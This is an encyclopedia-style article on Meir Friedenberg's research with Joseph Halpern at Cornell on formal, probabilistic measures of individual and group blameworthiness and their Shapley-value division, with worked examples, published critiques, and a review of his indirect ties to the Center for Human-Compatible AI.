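# Meir Friedenberg: research with Joseph Halpern at Cornell and links to the Center for Human-Compatible AI

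## Cornell, Joseph Halpern's research group and the Center for Human-Compatible AI

Meir Friedenberg is a computer scientist who worked at Cornell University with Joseph Halpern, a theorist of knowledge and causality. In their joint papers, they study how much blame a group and each of its members deserve for a bad outcome they could have prevented by coordinating, and what people or machines have to believe about one another before they can act together. Both papers are mathematical, with small invented cases to test the definitions. Friedenberg and Halpern wrote both with the design of artificial agents in mind.

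Most public information about Friedenberg comes from the title pages of his papers. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) lists both men at Cornell's Department of Computer Science and gives an email address there for Friedenberg. They wrote it for the 2019 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the main general AI conferences. In January 2019 Friedenberg also published a two-page paper alone, *Towards Formal Models of Blameworthiness* (Friedenberg, 2019), in the proceedings of a sister conference on AI, ethics and society (AIES) in Honolulu. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) gives the same department and email addresses as the 2019 joint paper.

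So his Cornell address runs from 2019 at the latest to March 2023. Both title pages list his department, but neither shows whether he was a doctoral student, a postdoctoral researcher or something else. He was most likely Halpern's doctoral student, since Halpern was the senior author on both joint papers. No thesis record or university page has been found that confirms this or dates his doctoral study.

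The documents support calling Halpern a co-author of Friedenberg's, and it is reasonable to guess that he was also Friedenberg's adviser. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctorates and advisers, lists sixteen students for Joseph Yehuda Halpern, the latest two with Cornell degrees from 2021. Friedenberg is not among them, but this is weak evidence because the project depends on readers to send in names. Its list also lacks Oliver Richardson, whom the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) describes as a Cornell doctoral student under Halpern.

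### Halpern's research on knowledge and causality

Joseph Halpern was born on 29 May 1953 and died on 13 February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Joseph Halpern*. He took a mathematics degree at the University of Toronto in 1975 and a doctorate at Harvard in 1981. Before the doctorate, he spent two years running the mathematics department of a secondary school in Bawku, Ghana, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Renaissance Man* (2026). He was a professor at Cornell from 1996, chaired the computer science department from 2010 to 2014, and died in Ithaca after having cancer. He won the Gödel Prize and the Dijkstra Prize, two of the highest awards in theoretical computer science, among other prizes. He once introduced himself to an audience of Princeton economists as a mathematician by training who called himself a computer scientist and worked on a subject studied mainly by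 philosophers.

That subject was knowledge. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which elected Halpern a member in 2015, credits him in its profile *Joseph Y. Halpern* with bringing reasoning about knowledge into the study of computing. In a network of machines, each machine holds some local data at a given moment, and many different histories of the whole network would have left it with exactly that data. By definition, the machine "knows" a fact if the fact is true in every one of those histories. This definition lets engineers prove theorems about what computers know without a theory of minds, and computer scientists adopted it as a standard way to show that a distributed system works correctly.

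A second notion, common knowledge, is much more demanding. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose machine A sends a message to machine B over a line that sometimes loses messages. If the message arrives, B knows its content, but A does not know that B has it. B can send a receipt, but then B does not know whether the receipt arrived. Each further receipt adds one level of "knows that", but no finite number of receipts produces common knowledge. Halpern analysed the problem in a 1990 paper with Yoram Moses, his former doctoral student at Stanford. Friedenberg and Halpern wrote in 2023 that, in practice, common knowledge often requires either truly synchronous message delivery, or a guaranteed limit on delivery time together with perfectly synchronized clocks. Few real systems have either. Their 2023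 paper starts from that difficulty and replaces knowledge with belief, which may be false.

Halpern also studies causality. In 2005 he and Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, published a framework for stating precisely what it means for one event to cause another. The full theory includes a definition of "actual cause", which is meant to handle difficult cases such as two people who each do enough alone to cause the same harm. Friedenberg's work with Halpern uses only the basic parts of the theory, causal models and interventions.

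### A committee vote as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that specify how each depends on the others. Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate their notation with a committee of five, in which member $i$ has an action variable $A_i$ that takes the value yes or no. They give only this part of the model because they only want to show how it records who controls which action. A complete model also needs other variables. Let $P$ be 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails, and let $U_1, \dots, U_5$ represent whatever influences each member's vote, such as conviction, a phone call from a constituent or a bad mood.

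The $U$ variables are *exogenous*: their values come from outside the model, which offers no account of them. The votes and the result are *endogenous*, and each has its own equation:

- $A_i = U_i$ for each member, so that members vote as their background influences incline them;
- $P = 1$ if at least three of the $A_i$ are yes, and $P = 0$ otherwise.

Fixing the values of all the exogenous variables produces one situation. For example, if members 1 and 2 lean towards yes and the other three lean towards no, the equations give two votes in favor, and the bill fails.

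In the paper's notation, the claim that the vote would have passed if member 3 had voted yes is the formula $[A_3 \leftarrow \text{yes}](P = 1)$. Checking it takes an intervention, which means replacing the equation $A_3 = U_3$ with $A_3 = \text{yes}$, keeping all other equations and background values the same, and recalculating. There are now three votes in favor, so the formula is true. If only member 1 had leaned towards yes, the same intervention would have produced two votes and the formula would have been false.

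Intervening on a vote differs from learning how someone voted. A reporter who learned that member 3 had voted yes might infer that public pressure had been strong that week, and so expect more yes votes from the others. An intervention changes member 3's vote directly, so it gives no reason to draw that inference. The effects of that change are what matter for blame, because blame depends on the difference a person's own action would have made.

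A committee member deciding how to vote does not know how the others lean. Friedenberg and Halpern represent that uncertainty by an epistemic state, which is a set of causal situations that someone considers possible, with a probability for each. Suppose member 3 thinks that each of the other four will vote yes with probability one half, independently. If she votes yes, the bill needs at least two of the four, which has probability 11/16. If she votes no, it needs at least three, which has probability 5/16. By her estimate, then, voting yes raises the bill's chance of passing by 6/16, or 37.5 percentage points. If she instead gives each colleague only a 10% chance of voting yes, the bill passes about 5.2% of the time with her support and about 0.4% of the time without it, a difference of less than five points. The committee and its rules are the same in both cases, but the amount of blame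 it would make sense to put on her for a no vote changes with her beliefs.

The epistemic state comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, then a cognitive scientist at MIT. Their version also includes a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Friedenberg and Halpern drop this function because their definition of blame does not need it. Their 2019 paper also allows each agent only one action, so a committee that debates, takes a straw poll and then votes would need a richer model. They left such sequences of actions to future work.

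### The tie to CHAI

CHAI started in 2016 at UC Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard university textbook on artificial intelligence. It has its headquarters at Berkeley and branches at Michigan and Cornell (Russell 2020, *Progress Report*). It aims to turn AI research towards systems that people can keep under control even when those systems make decisions as well as humans or better. Russell's main proposal is that machines should be uncertain about what people want and treat people's behavior as evidence about it, rather than being given a fixed objective. In September 2020 the center had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, around thirty graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of five.

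Halpern himself was a member of the center. By April 2018 the center was calling him "CHAI's Joseph Halpern", in its announcement of his paper with Kleiman-Weiner, *Joseph Halpern Publishes “Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness”* (2018). A memorial entry in the center's staff directory, *Our People*, describes him as a "former CHAI faculty member". The entry has no dates, so it is unclear whether he had left before his death or is called "former" only because he died. The directory also lists a second Cornell computer scientist, Bart Selman, among the current faculty.

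The center also counted the 2019 blame paper as its own output. Russell lists it, with both authors' names, in an appendix of publications. The appendix also includes Halpern's papers on protocols for electing a leader among networked computers, and one that Selman co-wrote on detecting hidden communities in networks, so CHAI seems to have listed whatever its faculty published, on any subject. The listing is therefore good evidence that a CHAI professor co-wrote the paper, but weak evidence that it grew out of a CHAI project. Russell's longer descriptions of selected work don't help settle this, because they leave out the Michigan and Cornell groups. Friedenberg and Halpern don't mention the center in their byline or acknowledgments.

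The evidence on whether Friedenberg himself was a member is indirect. In January 2019 CHAI (2019) published a list of its papers at that year's AAAI conference, and according to the heading it named only those authors "who are CHAI faculty". It credited *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* to Halpern alone, although Friedenberg co-wrote it, and a paper on multi-agent learning to Russell alone, although it had five other authors. Friedenberg's omission therefore shows only that he was not on the faculty.

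The center's 2020 appendix omits Friedenberg's two-page solo paper from the 2019 AIES conference, though it lists several other papers from that conference and papers by Berkeley students with no professor as co-author. If the center had regarded him as one of its researchers, it should have listed this paper too. The omission of so short a piece may be an oversight, but the simpler explanation is that his joint paper with Halpern was listed because of Halpern.

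The staff directory is weak evidence for the same conclusion. It includes alumni and many former interns, but not Friedenberg. It does list Oliver Richardson, another student of Halpern's who is also missing from the genealogy list, but as a former intern who worked with Adam Gleave, a Berkeley doctoral student. Belonging to Halpern's group at Cornell may never have been enough for an entry. The directory also dates from 2026, and no earlier version naming Friedenberg has been found. He may well have attended seminars or workshops at the Cornell branch without appearing in documents like these. The documents support a connection through Halpern, but they do not justify calling Friedenberg a "CHAI researcher".

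### Who paid for the work

In 2019 Friedenberg and Halpern thanked the US National Science Foundation for two grants, the Army Research Office for one, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a philanthropic funder with a program on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also recommended $5,555,550 over five years to UC Berkeley to launch CHAI, but Friedenberg and Halpern wrote at Cornell. They give grant numbers for the federal funding but not for the Open Philanthropy money. That money could have reached them through CHAI or in a separate award to Halpern, and no public document shows which.

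The 2023 acknowledgments no longer list Open Philanthropy. They credit a new Army Research Office grant and another from the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, a US Defense Department program for university research. Halpern also had separate funding from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Algorand Foundation, which promotes the Algorand blockchain. Friedenberg and Halpern wrote in 2023 that the Army and Defense Department grants had partly supported Friedenberg himself, whereas in 2019 they had written only that their grants supported "this work".

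## Blame for an individual and for a group: the 2019 definition

Friedenberg and Halpern argue that as autonomous systems spread, people will need a formal way to reason about moral responsibility. Courts will need one to assign legal responsibility, and engineers will need one to design systems that behave morally. Many accidents involve several agents, and Friedenberg and Halpern wanted to work out how far each is to blame. Friedenberg told the French-language news site Pieuvre that they had wanted a framework for applying philosophical and legal ideas to autonomous systems, which he thought would matter if such systems were going to become part of society.

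AIES's *Student Program* (2019) lists Friedenberg's solo paper among the accepted posters. The conference chose 24 students, paid for their registration and travel, and offered each of them two pages in the proceedings for an extended abstract. Friedenberg's was probably a summary of his work with Halpern, but its catalogue entry has no abstract, and nothing else on record shows whether it adds ideas to that work. The listing shows that he was a student in January 2019, and Pieuvre calls him a doctoral student.

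### Blame for one agent

The joint paper builds on the definition that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018. Suppose an agent performed action $a$, and the question is how much blame the agent deserves for an outcome $\varphi$. The calculation begins by comparing $a$ with some alternative action $a'$:

$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi} = \max\big(0,\ \Pr([A \leftarrow a]\varphi) - \Pr([A \leftarrow a']\varphi)\big)$$

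This number, delta, is how much less likely the outcome would have been if the agent had done $a'$ instead. The probabilities come from the epistemic state before the action. If $a'$ would not have made the outcome less likely, delta is 0.

Delta alone would blame people for failing to be heroes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Bob could have saved Tom's life by giving up his own. Bob did nothing and Tom died, so delta is 1, the highest possible value, yet few people would blame Bob. They therefore multiply delta by a factor that shrinks as the alternative gets more expensive, and then take the highest result over all the alternatives:

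$$db_N(a,\varphi) = \max_{a'}\ \delta_{a,a',\varphi}\cdot\frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

Here $c$ is the expected cost of an action, which can include effort, time, emotional strain and danger. The balance parameter $N$ must be larger than the cost of any available action. If the alternative costs no more than what the agent did, the factor is 1 and blame is not reduced.

In an invented example, a caretaker hears a pipe knocking and goes home, and the building floods. Going home cost nothing and left a 50% chance of a flood. Closing a valve would have cost 10 units and cut the chance to 30%. Staying to replace the pipe would have cost 40 units and cut it to 5%.

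| Alternative | Delta | Blame if N = 50 | Blame if N = 100 | Blame if N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the valve (cost 10) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.198 |
| Replace the pipe (cost 40) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.432 |

The caretaker's degree of blameworthiness is the larger number in each column. It is 0.16 for not closing the valve when $N$ is 50, and rises to 0.27 for not replacing the pipe when $N$ is 100. The choice of $N$ therefore affects both how much the caretaker is blamed and for which omission. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective, and they expect $N$ to vary with the situation.

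The definition concerns one particular outcome. In another of their cases, six people will die if an agent doesn't pull a lever. Pulling it can't save the first five, but it lowers the sixth person's chance of dying to 20%. An agent who leaves the lever alone gets no blame for the first five deaths and some blame for the sixth, for which delta is 0.8. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to a prosecutor deciding which charges to bring. A high score therefore applies only to that outcome, not to the decision as a whole. In the standard trolley problem, someone who diverts a trolley away from five people and kills one person is fully blameworthy for that one death. The definition ignores the agent's intention to save five lives, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention separately.

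### One hundred fishermen

The 2018 definition works poorly when the outcome depends on many people. In Friedenberg and Halpern's version of the tragedy of the commons, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if at least 10 of the fishermen overfish this year. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least 10 others will overfish. Since he expects the fish to die whatever he does, he takes as much as he can while they last. All the fishermen reason this way, and by the end of the year the fish are gone.

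A single fisherman makes a difference only if exactly nine of the other 99 overfish. Suppose he thinks each of the others will overfish with probability 20%, independently. He then expects about 20 of them to overfish, and the chance that exactly nine do is about 0.17%. His blame is therefore at most about 0.0017, before any discount for cost. If all 100 men hold the same belief, their individual blame adds up to at most about 0.17, although together they could easily have avoided the outcome.

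Friedenberg and Halpern reject the reply that the fishermen should have expected better of each other, because each man's prediction came true. The reply has some merit, since the predictions came true only because all the men acted on them. But that is a fact about the group, and a definition that takes everyone else's behavior as given leaves it out.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed the problem themselves and found it "somewhat disconcerting". They suggested treating the fishermen as one agent. A single agent controlling all the boats could have saved the fish, so the collective's blame would be close to 1. However, this treats 100 people as if they could effortlessly act as one person. Friedenberg and Halpern's main change is to account for the effort the group would need to get organized.

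### The price of acting together

In principle, one would do this by building a causal model of how the group might organize itself. The fishermen could lobby politicians for a cap on catches, or install sensors that record what each boat brings in. Friedenberg and Halpern think a complete model of such efforts may be prohibitively difficult, or even impossible, to build. They leave out the process and describe only its possible results. Each feasible effort produces a new epistemic state, and each state has a cost for the group that brings it about.

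With sensors, for example, fisherman $i$ might overfish with probability $p_i$, and these probabilities give a new chance that the fish die out. The cost includes installing the sensors and the expected costs of the fishing that follows. An epistemic state can also record side effects. If one fisherman proposes a boat trip to make everyone feel responsible for the lake, the calculation includes both that effect and any pollution the trip might cause.

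Let $\mathcal{E}_1$ be the epistemic state as things stood and $\mathcal{E}_2$ one that group $G$ could have brought about. Delta is now the amount by which $\varphi$ is more likely in $\mathcal{E}_1$ than in $\mathcal{E}_2$, or 0 if it is not more likely. The rest of the formula keeps its shape:

$$gb_N(G,\mathcal{E}_1,\varphi) = \max_{\mathcal{E}_2}\ \delta_{\mathcal{E}_1,\mathcal{E}_2,\varphi}\cdot\frac{N - \max(c(G,\mathcal{E}_2) - c(G,\mathcal{E}_1),\,0)}{N}$$

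The maximum covers only epistemic states that the group could reach at a finite cost. A group that could not have changed anything gets 0. Whether the members would have wanted to make the effort is irrelevant. Lobbying at a high cost still counts as something they could have done, even if they would have refused because of that cost.

Friedenberg and Halpern apply this to the fishermen without numbers, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the fish have a 99% chance of dying out as things stand, a system of fines would cut that to 9%, and $N$ is 100. If the fines would cost 10 units to arrange, group blame is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If no two fishermen speak the same language and arranging the fines would cost 98 units, group blame is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The fishermen's behavior and their expectations of one another are the same in both cases. The single-agent suggestion from 2018 gives nearly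 1 in both, which seems wrong for people who couldn't talk to each other.

The group need not include everyone, since a few powerful fishermen might be able to impose fines on the rest. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore require monotonicity, meaning that a group never has less blame than any smaller group inside it. If ten fishermen could have arranged the fines, a hundred that include those ten could have too.

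The requirement is sensible, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it is met. The cost for a group includes the expected costs of its own members' actions, so a bigger group has more costs to count. Suppose ten men could get the fines imposed at a cost of 10 units, which gives them a blame of 0.81, and the fines would cost the other ninety men 40 units. With everyone's costs counted, the blame of all 100 would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, less than that of the ten. Friedenberg and Halpern's requirement rules out cost functions like this one. A modeler could also fix the problem by giving each group the highest score of any group within it, which fits their remark that judging a group means considering what every part of it could have done.

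### Whose beliefs and whose costs

The definition works with any epistemic state and any cost function, and the result can depend heavily on where they come from. For one person, the usual choice of epistemic state is that person's own beliefs, but there are clear exceptions. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that it is safe to drive, and a doctor may sincerely believe that a drug is harmless because he never read its warning. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read it.

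The choice is harder for a group, because Friedenberg and Halpern say it is "certainly not clear" what a group's epistemic state would be. They allow either the beliefs of one member or society's view of what a reasonable person would believe, and ask only that whoever applies the definition say which they used. If one member's beliefs are used, that member's pessimism can lower the group's blame. A fisherman who is sure that nobody would ever agree to fines will assign a very high cost to coordination, so the group's blame according to his beliefs will be close to 0. The death of the fish confirms his forecast about overfishing, but it doesn't show whether people would have agreed to fines, because nobody tried them. Society's view therefore seems better when the group never looked into its options.

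Costs raise the same difficulty. Friedenberg and Halpern avoid modeling how people organize, but somebody still has to estimate what sensors or a new law would have cost and how well they would have worked. Halpern told Pieuvre that, for self-driving cars, designers or lawmakers could set the costs. If a government decided that no risk was acceptable, engineers could build a car that never overtakes, since overtaking makes an accident more likely. Setting costs this way makes sense for design but is more awkward for legal judgments, because a manufacturer that chose the costs would also be choosing the standard for judging its own cars.

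For these reasons, the numbers are more useful for comparing cases with the same inputs than for measuring blame in any one case. Friedenberg and Halpern do not claim that the numbers capture everything people mean by "blame". They note that the law also considers how far someone departed from a legal norm, which their definition leaves out. A fisherman who broke a legal quota and one who took the same catch where no quota existed would get the same score if their beliefs and costs matched. Friedenberg and Halpern planned experiments to test whether people blame a group less when coordination looks difficult. They thought the definitions might be a useful guide for cases involving self-driving cars even if people don't.

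### Knowing how to prevent the outcome

Naumov and Tao were working on the blame of groups at the same time, using logic rather than probability. In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2019), written for the same AAAI conference, a coalition is to blame for an outcome if it happened and the coalition could have prevented it. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018), a follow-up dated before the conference, adds that the coalition must have known how to prevent the outcome, meaning that one joint action would have worked in every situation the coalition could not tell apart from the real one.

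Naumov and Tao give the example of a self-driving truck whose brakes fail as it approaches a crossing. The driver of an approaching car can avoid a crash either by slowing down or by speeding up, depending on the truck's speed, which she does not know. She slows down, and they collide. Speeding up would have saved her, but she could not have known that, so Naumov and Tao do not blame her. If the car were self-driving and had received the truck's speed by radio, they would blame the car.

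The 2018 probabilistic definition can handle much of this without a separate condition. If the driver thinks the two speeds are equally likely and the maneuvers are equally burdensome, each leaves a 50% chance of a crash, so delta is 0 and she gets no blame. The definitions give different results when she has good evidence but isn't certain. If she is 99% sure that speeding up would work and slows down anyway, delta is 0.98, while Naumov and Tao still excuse her completely. A measure that allows degrees of blame seems better here, since people rarely know for certain that a precaution will work.

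Naumov and Tao's condition is less strict for groups than it sounds, because they define a coalition's knowledge as whatever follows from pooling its members' information, whether or not anyone has pooled it. In the lake example, assuming the fish survive if fewer than 10 men overfish, any coalition of 91 or more fishermen is to blame, because if they all hold back, at most nine men are left to overfish. No coalition of 90 is to blame, because the other ten could still kill off the fish. Both results would hold even if no two fishermen shared a language, since the definition ignores the difficulty of communicating. It also implies that a larger coalition is to blame whenever part of it is, which Naumov and Tao accept. They defend blaming groups this broadly by citing a headline about millennials being blamed for the decline of American cheese, which doesn't imply that no millennial likes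 it.

Their objection still has some force against Friedenberg and Halpern, who suggest that when a group could have reached the same result in several ways, its blame should be based on the least costly one. If the costs are society's, that could be a method none of the members had ever heard of, and the group would be blamed heavily for not using it. If a member's own beliefs and costs are used instead, a method he had never heard of would not count, but then his pessimism about fines would count too.

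## Dividing a group's blame among its members, and later work on the method

A court cannot work out what any one fisherman owes from a group score of 0.81 alone. To divide the group's blame among its members, Friedenberg and Halpern state three conditions that a fair division should meet, then use a theorem showing that only one rule meets all three.

### Three conditions and one rule

The first condition, *efficiency*, requires the members' individual shares of blame to add up to the blame of the whole group. The shares of a smaller subgroup need not add up to that subgroup's blame. A few fishermen who could not have saved the lake by themselves have almost no blame as a subgroup, but their individual shares may add up to more, because each share also reflects what that fisherman could have done with the rest of the group.

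*Symmetry* means that if two members trade places in the model, each taking over the other's actions and costs, they also trade blame.

A member's marginal contribution to a group is the amount by which the group's blame rises when she joins it. *Strong monotonicity* requires that if her marginal contribution to every possible group is at least as large in one scenario as in another, her own blame is at least as large in the first scenario.

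In 1985 H. Peyton Young proved that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. Lloyd Shapley had introduced it in 1953 as a way to share out the gains from cooperation, and others later used it to split the cost of shared resources. For a member $j$ of a full group with $M$ members, the blame is

$$db(j,\varphi)=\sum_{G \ni j}\frac{(|G|-1)!\,(M-|G|)!}{M!}\,\big(gb(G,\varphi)-gb(G\setminus\{j\},\varphi)\big)$$

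The sum runs over every group $G$ that includes $j$, and the last bracket is $j$'s marginal contribution to that group. If the members walk into a room one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that $j$ enters just after the other members of $G$ and before everyone else. A member's blame is therefore the average rise in group blame when she enters.

The monotonicity requirement on group blame ensures that no member's share is negative. With one agent, the formula reduces to the 2018 definition if deciding has no cost.

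An example in Baier, Funke and Majumdar's *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) shows the appeal of averaging over all groups, as the Shapley value does. In a game with three players, players 1 and 3 together could have changed the outcome, and so could players 2 and 3. An older measure, published by Halpern and Hana Chockler in 2004, is based only on the smallest such group each player belongs to. It gives all three players 1/2, although player 3 was needed in both groups. The Shapley value gives player 3 two thirds and the others one sixth each.

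### A committee that failed to pass a bill

Friedenberg and Halpern apply the method to a committee of seven, where a bill needs four yes votes. All seven agree that it should pass, but members may have reasons to vote no themselves, such as their constituents' opinions. Members 1 to 5 vote no, and the bill fails.

Member 1 thought that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She thought that any coalition of $n$ members could apply social pressure at a cost of $100n$, raising the chance of a yes vote for everyone, including people outside the coalition, by $5n$ percentage points. If she was in the coalition, she could also switch her own vote at an additional cost of 2,000. Given these beliefs, the committee's blame is about 0.390 and her own is about 0.073.

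The published example gives no value for the balance parameter $N$. The calculations here use $N = 5{,}000$ because that value reproduces all the example's figures to three decimal places.

If nobody applies pressure and member 1 votes no, the bill needs four of the other six votes and passes 54.4% of the time. If all seven apply pressure, each of the other six votes yes with 95% probability, and the bill passes 99.8% of the time, a difference of 0.453. The pressure costs 700, so the discount is 4,300/5,000, or 0.86, and the committee's blame is 0.453 × 0.86 = 0.390. If member 1 also switched her vote, the bill would be slightly more likely to pass, but the cost would rise to 2,700 and the blame would fall to about 0.21.

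Alone, she has different options. If she applies pressure and switches her vote, the bill needs only three of the other six, each now at 65%, and passes 88.3% of the time. The difference is 0.338, the cost is 2,100 and the blame is 0.196. The other six are interchangeable in her eyes, so only the size of the coalition matters:

| Coalition size once member 1 joins | Blame without her | Blame with her | Her marginal contribution |
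|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.216 | 0.115 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.269 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 0.269 | 0.328 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.368 | 0.039 |
| 6 | 0.368 | 0.387 | 0.020 |
| 7 | 0.387 | 0.390 | 0.003 |

She is equally likely to enter the room at any of the seven positions, so her blame is the average of the last column, 0.073. Her vote matters only in the first two rows. From three members on, pressure alone gives the higher score, and she contributes only as one more person applying pressure.

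The other committee members differ from her in one respect each:

| Member | Difference from member 1 | Committee's blame | Own blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Switching her vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | Pressure costs 150n | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | Others start at 40% | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

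Member 2 deserves more blame than member 1 because voting yes would have been easier for her. The committee's blame stays the same, since the best plan for all seven doesn't involve her changing her vote. Her easier switch matters in smaller coalitions because it is now the best option for those with up to four members.

Member 3's figures are less intuitive, because the committee's blame falls while her own rises slightly. She has less faith in social pressure, so she thinks the committee could have done less, which lowers its blame. Friedenberg and Halpern explain that one person's action can matter more when the group lacks good alternatives. There is a second reason in the calculation. Member 1 thinks six people applying pressure already get the bill to 98%, so a seventh hardly helps. Member 3 thinks six people get it only to 87.5%, and her marginal contribution as the seventh is 0.026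 instead of 0.003.

Even without member 7, the six individual figures add up to 0.487, more than the 0.390 that member 1 assigns to the whole committee. This doesn't violate efficiency, because each row uses a different member's beliefs or costs, and efficiency holds only within a single set of beliefs and costs. By member 1's beliefs, she carries 0.073 of the blame and each of the other six carries about 0.053, which adds up to 0.390.

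Members 6 and 7 voted yes, but that division, using member 1's beliefs, gives them the same 0.053 as the four others who voted no. Friedenberg and Halpern do not discuss this odd result. Member 1's beliefs date from before the vote, when she could not tell the six apart, so symmetry requires equal shares. To treat yes and no voters differently, a judge would have to use an epistemic state that distinguishes them, such as one based on what each had said in advance.

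### Doubts about efficiency

The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that collective responsibility can't always be divided. He compared it to the flavor of a delicious stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient has a definite share in it. Friedenberg and Halpern recognize that he would probably reject efficiency, the requirement that the members' shares add up to the group's total blame, and they don't try to refute him. The Shapley value assigns shares even in the cases he had in mind. If ten people could have prevented a disaster only by all acting together, each gets a tenth of the blame. That share follows from symmetry and efficiency, not from anything particular to one of the ten.

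Kaushik Basu, an economist at Cornell, doubts that there is a total amount of moral blame to divide. In *The Samaritan's Curse* (2020), he cites the 2019 paper as an example of applying game theory to group responsibility, and he thanks Friedenberg in the acknowledgments. His argument rests on an invented game in which two rich players each choose A, B or C, and their choices also determine what a poor bystander earns. Selfish players settle on B and B, which gives them $104 each and the bystander $6. A good Samaritan then teaches them to value the bystander's income as much as their own. They now settle on C and C, and the bystander gets only $4. Both would prefer A and A, which would give the bystander $20, but neither can bring that about alone, and if they reached it, each would be tempted to switch.

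Some philosophers hold that in such cases the group is responsible in a way that doesn't reduce to its members. Basu thinks there is no natural reason to hold the group morally responsible. Society may still create penalties and rewards that lead to better outcomes, which he calls "conferred morality". Friedenberg and Halpern would ask how hard it would have been for the two players to make a binding agreement. If it was easy, the pair is to blame and each player gets half the blame. Basu could accept a penalty of that size as a useful incentive while denying that it measures any moral fault. His objection therefore applies more to how the numbers are interpreted than to their use in designing rules.

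Another problem with efficiency is that it dilutes blame. Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, consider two people who shoot a third at the same moment. According to some intuitions, including the legal theory of complicity, each is more than half as responsible as a lone shooter. Suppose either bullet would have killed, and neither shooter could have influenced the other. Neither could have prevented the death alone, but together they could have prevented it without any sacrifice, so the Shapley value gives each of them 0.5, while a lone shooter gets 1. With 100 interchangeable fishermen and a group score of 0.81, each man's share is only about 0.008, though that is almost five times the most he could get under the 2018 definition in the same example.

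Courts sometimes don't divide liability in this way. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full damages from any one defendant, who must then try to recover part of the money from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern answer that penalties depend on more than blame, and that a division becomes relevant again when the defendant who paid pursues the rest. They cite Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez, who found in 2016 that the Shapley value gives reasonable results in a class of injury cases and seems to fit some earlier court decisions. This is a good answer about who should pay, but it doesn't address the intuition that each of the two shooters is guilty of a whole murder. For anyone who shares that intuition, the Shapley figures are best read only as shares within one case. Baier and colleagues note that their own, similar measure compares players within a given model,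 whereas Chockler and Halpern designed theirs for comparisons across models.

### When better behavior earns more blame

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) make the most detailed criticism, which concerns incentives, in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They study teams of agents that act repeatedly, measure how far a team fell short of the best result it could have achieved, and compare ways to divide that shortfall. One property they want is performance monotonicity, which means that an agent's blame should not go up if it changes its behavior so that the team does at least as well while the others' behavior stays fixed.

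They prove that no method can have this property along with efficiency, symmetry and the rule that agents who make no difference get no blame. The Shapley value satisfies those three conditions, so it cannot have this property.

In an invented example, two rescuers can each follow plan A or plan B, and they could have agreed on one without giving anything up. The rescue succeeds if both follow A, has a 40% chance of success if both follow B, and fails if they choose different plans. The second rescuer follows B.

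- If the first rescuer follows A, the rescue fails. She could have added 40 points by changing to B, but adds nothing once her partner has changed to A. Her blame is the average of 0.4 and 0, which is 0.2.
- If she follows B, the rescue has a 40% chance, the best she can achieve given his choice. Now neither could have improved matters alone, but together they could have added 60 points. Her blame is the average of 0 and 0.6, which is 0.3.

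She did the more helpful thing and got more blame for it. Friedenberg and Halpern's definition gives the same numbers here, so the criticism applies to their method too. This may be tolerable in a judgment after the fact, since by following B she did help lock the pair into the worse plan, but it is a real defect for an artificial agent that tries to minimize its own blame.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also found the effect in a simulation. One agent steers a figure across a grid with dangerous squares, and another can override its moves but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent plans its interventions using a model of the first, and the researchers varied the model's accuracy. The second agent should get the least blame when its model is correct, but it didn't under the Shapley value.

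The simplest of the several alternatives they compare, marginal contribution, blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. The Banzhaf index averages an agent's marginal contributions over all coalitions, weighting each coalition equally. They also propose a new rule, average participation, which takes the improvement each coalition could have made, splits it equally among the members who matter in at least one coalition, and averages the results.

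In another simulation, four agents all make the wrong choice, and the team does well only if at least $m$ of them change. The total blame that each rule assigns, as a percentage of the actual shortfall, follows from the definitions:

| Rule | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Banzhaf index | 50% | 150% | 150% | 50% |
| Marginal contribution | 400% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
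| Average participation | 100% | 73% | 33% | 7% |

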